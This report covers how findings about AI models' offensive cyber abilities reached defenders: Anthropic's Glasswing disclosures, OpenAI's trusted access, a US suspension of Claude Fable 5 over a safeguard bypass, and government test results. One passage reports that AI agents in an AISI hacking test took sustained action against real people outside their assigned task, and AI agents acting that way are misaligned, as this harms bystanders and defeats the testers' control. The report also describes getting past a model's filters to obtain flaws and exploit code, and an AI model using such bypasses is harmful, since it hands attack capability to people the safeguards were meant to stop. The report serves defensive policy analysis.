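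Businesses repaired their own code much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product based on a public Claude model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. These businesses had paid staff and didn't need to coordinate with outside volunteers. The Atlantic Council reported in June that open-source projects and the companies supporting them were shifting their efforts away from finding flaws.

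### The figures in November

By November 2, the model, its successors and other Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws of all severities. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) said it had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. The comparable figures for May were 1,596 reports and 97 patches, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post by Coopersmith (2026) to a mailing list for open-source security.

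The share of reported flaws that had been patched had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Some of those reports are probably wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an independent check.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, was more critical. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, and 15 new ones since September, in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. The ledger probably understates the repairs. Garrity, who had traced 442 entries in the public catalog of software flaws to Anthropic, says the company updates the ledger in occasional batches. Anthropic's total of 629 patches is the better estimate, though it is still small next to the number of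 findings.

Garrity's evidence on duplicates is stronger. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. He had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. The duplicates also weaken Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings checked by outside firms were real, because that figure includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix.

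He also noted that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 cataloged flaws, and doubted that such flaws were much use to them. He may be right, but attackers would also exploit few flaws if the program were working, since its purpose is to repair flaws before attackers find them. The 442 probably leave out most of the flaws that Glasswing's partners found in their own products.

In October, Anthropic said it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the company launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. This helps projects with people to spare, but it moves the checking onto maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November.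 Of those, he decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were of low severity, and he was still undecided about the other 9.

Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadlines in January 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a default of 30 days before the company publishes a serious flaw and 45 days for others, with a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress. Anthropic also says it will try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many reports. Thirty days is enough for a typical repair, which takes two weeks on average, but a project with a long queue will need the extension or will need reports to arrive more slowly.

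### OpenAI's trusted access program

OpenAI gave access to many more people from the start. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program began in February 2026, and individuals such as security consultants could apply through an automated identity check. In April it expanded to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams that protect critical software, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Anthropic instead chose which companies could use Mythos Preview.

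At the same time, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its public model that refused fewer security requests. It could also examine compiled programs for flaws without their source code, which helps defenders who rely on suppliers' software.

In an example from OpenAI, the public version of GPT-5.5 declined to write an attack on a known flaw in React, software used to build websites, and offered to write a tool for detecting vulnerable versions instead. For a verified member, the same model built a vulnerable test server and an attack to use against it. Membership removed a restriction from a model the public already had, so members had less of a head start than Glasswing's partners.

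OpenAI became more selective as its models improved. In August it split its Daybreak security program into Blue and Red tiers and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved users only, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. On November 5 it announced GPT-6 Cyber, at first for a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within the limits that researchers set. Anthropic instead widened access, starting with about 50 organizations and admitting more as it developed better safeguards.

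### The export-control directive of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had filters that blocked most security work. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was for a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. This was the first known use of US export controls to restrict a specific frontier model on national security grounds, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

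Fortune (2026) reported that the government feared users could get around the safeguards. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The concern was reasonable, because a bypass that opened the model's full abilities to the public would have ended defenders' head start immediately.

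Anthropic denied that the bypass did this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger, and argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new frontier models. In later tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they make the shutdown look disproportionate. The shutdown also cut off the Mythos 5 partners, even though bypassing Fable's filters would have given them nothing they didn't already have.

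The Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to notify officials of significant bypasses. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

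Defenders probably lost little time to the shutdown. The first US organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 had gone two weeks without it, and others waited longer, but they had used it for only three days before the shutdown. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), but its filters had already made it a poor tool for security work.

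The episode still showed that early access is less durable than a warning, because a government can cut off a model in an evening but cannot take back what defenders already know. A company that relies on one restricted model for its repair work needs a way to continue without it, especially if many of its engineers are foreign nationals.

### Terms in December 2026

Defenders can now benefit from a Mythos-class model without using it directly. Since August, business customers of Claude Security have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask the model to build an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also describes plans to put the model inside other companies' security products, which hospitals and utilities already use. In the same announcement, Anthropic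 promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, including credits for using the model to patch it.

Direct access still requires approval. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had loosened restrictions on Anthropic's public models for vetted security staff. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the combined program has three levels of access. Security teams apply for the level that suits their work, and existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access.

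The newest version, Mythos 5.2, is open to vetted security teams and life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. That is about two-thirds less than Mythos Preview, which cost $25 and $125 once a participant's credits ran out. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to watch for misuse, which could deter a bank or hospital with strict confidentiality rules. Some approved security customers who already have an exemption can keep it while Anthropic develops a system that monitors use but leaves the data in the customer's own storage.

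## Government testing institutes and what they pass on

Government testers, like Glasswing's partners, had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they wanted to know how well it could carry out cyberattacks. The main institutes doing this work are the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Both can check a developer's account of its own model. They don't run hospitals or power grids, so their findings protect people only if someone passes them on to defenders.

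### What developers hand over

CAISI works through voluntary agreements. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

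The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. By that date it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers who get only refusals learn how the safeguards behave, but can't tell what the model could do for an attacker who got around them. CAISI can also test in classified settings, which presumably lets officials use knowledge about weapons that they could not share with a company.

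Access before release often gives testers only a short window to learn as much as possible and then write a report, an AISI staff member explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. This was one reason the institute invested early in automated tests. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026, only days before its release, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Four days is enough to run an existing test but leaves little time to build a new one, such as for a make of pump controller that existing tests don't cover.

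Outsiders know least about what the institutes are allowed to disclose. NIST describes the CAISI agreements as supporting information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, but does not say what CAISI may publish or whether a developer can object. The text of AISI's agreements does not appear to be public either. When an institute publishes nothing about a model, a defender such as a power company can't tell whether the testers found nothing alarming or found something they aren't allowed to discuss.

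### The TRAINS taskforce

In the US, other federal agencies can take part in CAISI's tests and see what they find. They do this through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the US AI Safety Institute set up on November 20, 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

- the Defense Department, with its digital and AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA)
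- the Energy Department, along with ten national laboratories
- Homeland Security, the parent department of CISA, and CISA itself
- the National Institutes of Health

The taskforce's members develop tests together and assess risks in areas including hacking, critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies.

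CISA's playbook has no place for a report that a model is good at hacking. Its membership in the taskforce partly makes up for this, because its staff can learn about such a model from a test. But the founding members did not include the Environmental Protection Agency, which is the lead agency for water, or the Treasury, which is the lead for finance. Either may have joined since, as NIST hasn't named the newer members in its announcement. NIST describes the taskforce's job as testing and risk assessment, and mentions no duty to warn the companies that run infrastructure.

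### AISI's test of Mythos Preview

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers build for a model to attack. AISI had two when it tested Mythos Preview. In one, The Last Ones, the model has to steal data from a protected database inside a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, which the testers group into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The model explores the network, breaks into a machine, steals login details and uses them to move between machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The other range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps.

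AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, of up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to finish the range and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The table shows how many attempts at each range succeeded, including results that AISI published later.

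| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, as first tested | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

An attacker can make up for a success rate of three in ten by trying again. If each attempt has a 30% chance and the attempts are independent, four of them give a 76% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76). On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder. AISI's ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack.

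AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defenses. The model's failure on the Cooling Tower range gave waterworks no reason to think they were safe, because the model got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems and its ability to tamper with machinery remained largely untested.

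A month later, AISI published results for a newer version of the same model, which completed both ranges, so the earlier reassurance no longer held. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) gives the publication date as May 13. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was twice as good at The Last Ones, but completing Cooling Tower was new. A defender who had read only the April result would have been out of date, even though no new product had been announced.

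GPT-5.5 scored within the margin of error of Mythos Preview on expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Defenders therefore could not treat the danger as confined to one model that its developer had restricted.

AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February AISI estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of every 8 months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimates rest on few long tasks, but a utility that reviews its cyber risks once a year could reasonably conclude that it should review them more often.

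### Zero Energy, the harder test

AISI spent five months building a better-defended range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and software that monitors computers for attacks. Unlike in AISI's earlier ranges, the builders planted no route for the model to find.

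On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the range without human help. The models had to obtain the stored form of an administrator's password, starting with network access but no login details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI reported that the models tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired tools, which it had not seen in earlier ranges.

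*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test's limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had no security team to respond, and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. A router error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines exposed to the outside. The perfect score therefore overstates how easily the models could have broken in from the internet. The result is still a large advance on April's, when the best model beat a much weaker network in three of ten attempts.

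Testing can also stop. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, outside their assigned task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. By October 1 it could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause. It is unclear whether AISI had tested the model beforehand, but its Zero Energy result for the model came almost three months after release.

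### Where the Mythos finding went

AISI's Mythos result had several possible routes to the people who run systems. The public record covers the early steps much better than the later ones.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 7 | AISI tests Mythos Preview | Documented, without exact dates |
| By April 14 | AISI publishes its scores and basic advice | Documented |
| May 13 | AISI publishes the newer version's scores | Documented |
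| By mid-June | NCSC issues guidance on frontier AI and software flaws | Documented, but its link to the test is unclear |
| June 22 | Six cyber agencies issue a joint warning | Documented, but it cites no test |
| Unknown | A sector body sends the finding to its members | Possible |
| Unknown | An operator changes its systems because of the finding | Possible |

Anthropic was the easiest recipient to reach because it had supplied the model. AISI usually writes reports, so the company probably got the results before the public did. It is unclear whether Anthropic changed anything in response.

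AISI uses its measurements to inform the government's preparations and works with bodies, such as the NCSC, that publish advice for businesses. Before the Mythos result appeared, AISI and the NCSC had published a joint post on using AI for defense, which AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* summarizes. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that result to security professionals within a week of Anthropic's announcement. By mid-June the NCSC was advising organizations to identify which of their systems were exposed to the internet and which suppliers' software they relied on, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*.

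Other public bodies pass on the general warning. In Northern Ireland, NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* gives organizations similar advice and refers them to the NCSC's website. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* warns about Mythos Preview by name, but relies on Anthropic's claim that the model can turn unknown flaws into working attacks. An independent test would have supported the warning better.

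AISI itself is the best-documented operator. In a two-week exercise, its staff used several frontier models to search a test version of the institute's research platform. They found and fixed several problems, including a cloud setting that let malicious actors impersonate other users. AISI also worked with the UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre on a similar study. In both cases, testers' skills reached organizations that run systems, but both organizations were inside government. The organizations also needed people who could use the models, which a warning alone does not provide.

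### The Five Eyes warning of June 22

The clearest public warning came from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The heads of six cyber agencies, including the NCSC, CISA and the NSA, told company leaders that frontier models would probably exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They meant the warning for small businesses, large organizations and infrastructure, and governments.

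Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) recommends five measures:

1. Take systems off the internet and limit access where it isn't needed.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Deal with old systems that their makers no longer support.
4. Strengthen login checks and restrict who can use critical systems.
5. Prepare and rehearse a response, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

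The agencies admitted that these actions "are not new". They also urged organizations to use AI to find flaws and spot unusual behavior.

Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) called the Five Eyes statement light on details and said it mostly restated core security advice. The Next Web's *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* pointed out that the statement also set no deadline and named no model or developer. The NSA and CISA had access to government testing through TRAINS, and the NCSC worked with AISI, so unpublished results may have informed the statement, but readers could not tell whether they had.

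Later events supported the advice itself. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not yet risen comparably. The patching probably owed more to AI tools that find flaws, including Mythos Preview, than to a three-page statement. On November 24 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks using AI, so the estimate of "months" was about right. None of the weaknesses exploited were new (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026), and organizations that had followed the familiar advice in June would have been better protected.

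The statement's lack of evidence was a more serious weakness than its lack of novelty. Many organizations had heard the same advice for years and not followed it, usually because the work costs money or interrupts service. To justify the work now, a security manager needs to tell the board what has changed. AISI's published results would have helped, since they showed that a model could carry out a whole attack without an expert. The statement also listed its five measures without separating those that take days from those that take years.

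The NCSC was much more specific in December, when its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) responded to the Zero Energy result on the day AISI published it. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organizations to start with systems exposed to the internet, patch them within hours instead of days, and take offline any old systems they could not maintain. It also warned that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization.

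The NCSC expected open-weight models to reach similar abilities during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they trail by four to six months. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September 4, so with that lag an equivalent open-weight model would arrive between early January and early March. An organization that first learned of the danger on December 1 would have five weeks to three months to prepare. It might have longer, because AISI has warned that past lags do not show whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps as quickly.

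### What confidentiality buys and costs

Developers want test results kept private to protect trade secrets and to avoid helping attackers. Because the tests are voluntary, a company that expected every embarrassing result to become public could leave its safeguards on during testing or refuse to take part. Without some promise of confidentiality, CAISI would probably have completed far fewer than 40 evaluations.

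A hospital or a maker of pump controllers gets nothing from a result that only CAISI and the developer see. If testers found that a model could attack a certain controller, the agencies in TRAINS might learn of it while the manufacturer did not. Confidentiality also makes it harder for defenders to judge public warnings, because they can't compare a developer's claims with what government testers found.

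AISI's experience suggests that it can publish its conclusions without losing developers' cooperation. Anthropic gave it a newer version of Mythos Preview after AISI published its April results, and OpenAI supplied GPT-6.2 Astra before release in November. However, both developers had already described their models as unusually dangerous, and AISI's findings supported those descriptions. A developer might be less willing to have AISI publish a result that contradicted its assurances that a model was safe.

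The institutes also publish findings together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), released on July 23, 2026, covers, among other things, the Chinese model's ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Testers do not need the developer to give them access to open-weight models, but their warnings come late because attackers may already have the model.

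For an unreleased model, an institute can leave out the attack methods and still tell defenders what they need. AISI's account of The Last Ones gives the goal, the scores and the missing defenses. A network manager can compare that description with their own network, and an attacker learns little from it. Institutes could send the same information to sector bodies before publishing it. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days before it published the result on December 1, and the NCSC knew early enough to have its advice ready that day. A short confidential notice during those 18 days would have let Health-ISAC prepare guidance on old servers and remote logins and send it to hospitals the same day.

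## What financial authorities told banks about deepfake fraud and Mythos

Banks are easier to warn than most defenders because their supervisors can call in a chief executive or demand a written plan. Between 2024 and 2026, financial authorities warned banks about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video and audio that criminals use to pass identity checks or impersonate people) and about Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws. They issued the main deepfake advisories after criminals had used deepfakes against banks, but they warned the heads of the largest US banks about Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the model.

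### New York's letter of October 2024

On October 16, 2024, the New York State Department of Financial Services sent the banks and insurers it regulates a letter about AI and cybersecurity. The department had seen a marked rise in attacks involving deepfakes, according to National Law Review's *DFS Issues Circular Letter Addressing Cybersecurity Risks Related to AI* (2024).

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) was most specific about logins. It advised firms to avoid text-message codes and voice or video checks that a deepfake could pass, according to Alston & Bird's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Artificial-Intelligence-Related Cybersecurity Risks* (2024). The department preferred digital certificates, which use cryptography to prove that a device or user is genuine, and physical security keys, which a criminal can't get by cloning a customer's voice.

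The department also wanted firms to train everyone, including the board, to recognize deepfakes. Training could include practice calls with imitated voices, and staff should know what to do when someone urgently asks for a money transfer.

The letter created no new rules, but in *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Industry Letter* (2024), Mayer Brown expected it to shape how the department judged firms' security. An existing rule required firms to have multi-factor authentication (two or more proofs of identity) for all users, including customers, by November 1, 2025. Firms therefore had about a year to install a system, and the letter identified which kinds to avoid.

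### The FinCEN alert

Four weeks later, on November 13, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) sent an alert to financial institutions. FinCEN collects the reports that banks must file when they suspect a crime. FinCEN (2024) had seen an increase in reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, but it did not publish a count.

In these schemes, criminals often used AI to alter or invent the photo on a passport or driver's license, combined it with stolen or made-up personal details, and opened an account. The account could then receive the proceeds of other crimes, such as check fraud. Banks often discovered the fakes only when they rechecked documents they had accepted.

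FinCEN listed nine warning signs:

- A customer's photo looks altered or doesn't fit other details, such as the customer's age.
- The customer's identity documents contradict one another.
- During a live check, the customer uses a webcam plugin, or blames technical trouble and asks to switch to another channel.
- The customer refuses multi-factor authentication.
- The photo matches one in an online gallery of AI-generated faces.
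- Detection software flags the photo or video as a deepfake.
- Detection software flags the customer's written answers or profile as AI-generated.
- The customer's location or device doesn't match the documents.
- A new or little-used account makes rapid transactions, sends large sums to risky recipients such as gambling sites, or has many reversed payments.

FinCEN cautioned that no single sign proves fraud. It asked banks to include a standard code, "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD", when reporting suspected cases. Banks were already legally required to report suspicious activity, and FinCEN offered the rest of the alert as guidance.

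The nine signs are useful to someone reviewing a new account, but they would have done much less against the largest theft FinCEN cited. In February 2024, CNN reported that a finance worker had paid $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. The worker was a real employee making a real payment, so the company's bank would have seen few of the signs. The bank receiving the money might have noticed a new account with sudden large payments. New York's advice about urgent transfers fits this kind of theft better.

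The two authorities also disagreed about live checks. FinCEN recommended asking customers to confirm their identity by audio or video. It acknowledged that criminals could generate convincing answers, but thought inconsistencies might reveal the fraud. That becomes less likely as deepfakes improve, so New York's preference for security keys was the safer advice.

### Why the alerts trailed the fraud

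Criminals could get usable voice-cloning tools by March 2023 at the latest, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was warning families about them. FinCEN cites most of the earlier events in this sequence.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 20, 2023 | The FTC warns that scammers are using AI in fake family emergencies |
| During 2023 | Banks' reports of suspected deepfakes begin to rise |
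| September 2023 | The NSA, the FBI and CISA publish advice on deepfake threats to organizations |
| February 4, 2024 | CNN reports the $25 million theft |
| March 2024 | The Treasury publishes a report on AI risks in finance |
| October 16, 2024 | New York sends its letter |
| November 13, 2024 | FinCEN issues its alert |
| July 22, 2025 | Sam Altman warns a Federal Reserve conference about voice authentication |

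FinCEN's alert came nearly 20 months after the FTC's warning and nine months after the report of the $25 million theft. Much of this delay comes from how FinCEN learns about crime. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires it to publish patterns and trends drawn from banks' filings, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls* (2024). A trend can appear in those filings only after many banks have noticed and reported the same kind of crime.

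Even if everyone works quickly, a FinCEN alert about a new fraud method can come months after the first theft. A criminal might open an account with a fake passport in January, and the bank might suspect nothing until stolen money starts to arrive in April, then file its report in May. FinCEN then needs similar reports from other banks before it can tell a new method from an isolated case, and its staff must work out which signs the cases share. For a broader study of identity fraud, published in January 2024, FinCEN used reports from 2021.

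Banks can report only the deepfakes they suspect, so the filings also omit the most convincing ones. The warning signs therefore probably describe less skilled criminals better.

A warning based on the tools themselves could have come sooner. Someone who tested a voice-cloning program in early 2023 could have told banks that it fooled their phone systems, without waiting for a theft. But these tools came from many makers, and some were open source, so no single company was responsible for warning banks. FinCEN's method was slower, but it produced advice based on real cases.

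### Altman's warning at the Federal Reserve

On July 22, 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Federal Reserve conference on large banks that a serious fraud crisis was coming. He said he was terrified that some institutions still let customers move money after a voice check, which AI had "fully defeated," according to the Associated Press's *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’* (2025). He expected fake video to become as hard to detect as fake voices.

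Altman also said others had tried to warn people that a tool could exist even if its developer kept it private. He expected "some bad actor" to release one "very, very soon", as Axios' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI "fraud crisis" targeting consumer accounts* (2025) reports.

Altman's warning about voice checks was not new. The FTC had warned the public about AI-assisted scams more than two years before he spoke, and New York had advised against voice checks nine months before. His warning about video was closer to a forecast, but he gave no test results or date that a bank could use to plan a replacement. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's top bank supervisor, replied that new methods of verification "might be something we can think about partnering on". Some banks have since abandoned voice authentication.

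By 2026, supervisors were giving more attention to hacking. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, mentioned more convincing scams as one of several dangers from frontier AI, along with faster cyberattacks and more disruptive outages, in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (Bailey, 2026).

### The meeting of April 7, 2026

The Mythos warning began with a private meeting at the Treasury. On April 7, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of several of the largest US banks. Many of them were already in Washington for an industry meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The chief executives of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase could not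 attend, but his bank was already a Glasswing partner.

Nobody has published a record of the meeting, so accounts of it rest mostly on unnamed sources. The officials wanted banks to know the risks from Mythos and similar models and to protect their systems. They also urged the executives to use Mythos to look for flaws in those systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed on television that Bessent and Powell had discussed the cyber risks with the bankers.

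Anthropic had briefed senior officials and "key industry stakeholders" before the announcement, according to a Reuters source cited in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). It is unclear whether Bessent and Powell also had results from government tests, but their warning was more credible because the administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time and had little reason to promote its products. Some of Bloomberg's sources thought Powell's presence showed that the concern was about the whole financial system and unrelated to that dispute.

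None of the flaws Anthropic described in its announcement was in a bank's own software. The closest example was a web browser attack that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Only the browser's maker could fix the flaw, but the bank's customers could lose money because of it.

### What the US banks changed

The clearest change came within days, when Wall Street banks began testing Mythos on their own systems. Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley reportedly had access by April 24, according to Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026). Those are four of the five banks whose heads attended the meeting. The banks have not said how many flaws they found or what they repaired, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the testing made them.

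After the warning, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told companies in *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) to install patches faster, examine their software suppliers, restrict access to their systems and get better at detecting intruders. The firm acknowledged that none of this was new, and added that fast patching depends on a complete inventory of devices and programs and enough trained staff to test each patch.

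At the end of May, US regulators still had not followed up the meeting with formal expectations for banks on the subject, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that by October, US and European regulators were examining banks' AI agents, their safeguards against attack and their ability to recover from serious disruption.

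### Supervisors in Canada and the UK

The warning took longer to reach banks in other countries, and longer still to appear in writing.

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action | Days after April 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Met bank chief executives | 0 |
| April 10 | Bank of Canada and finance ministry | Met bank executives | 3 |
| April 22 | Bank of England's industry group | Discussed Mythos | 15 |
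| April 29 | Canada's banking regulator | Emailed banks and insurers | 22 |
| May 15 | Bank of England, FCA and UK Treasury | Published a joint statement | 38 |
| July 7 | European Central Bank | Ordered written action plans | 91 |

Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, emailed the heads of technology, security and risk at banks and insurers. The email named Mythos and warned that such models "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". It reached people who could change a patching schedule themselves, and it went well beyond the largest banks. The public learned of it only in July, through an access-to-information request, according to *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government blacked out parts of the released copy, so it is unclear exactly what the regulator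 recommended.

Bailey seems to have learned about Mythos from the news. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) reports him saying on April 14 that he had woken up, he thought the previous Friday, to find that Anthropic might have found a way to crack the "whole cyber risk world" open. That Friday was three days after the Washington meeting. He may have been speaking loosely, but he also heads the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, so he was an obvious person for Washington to call.

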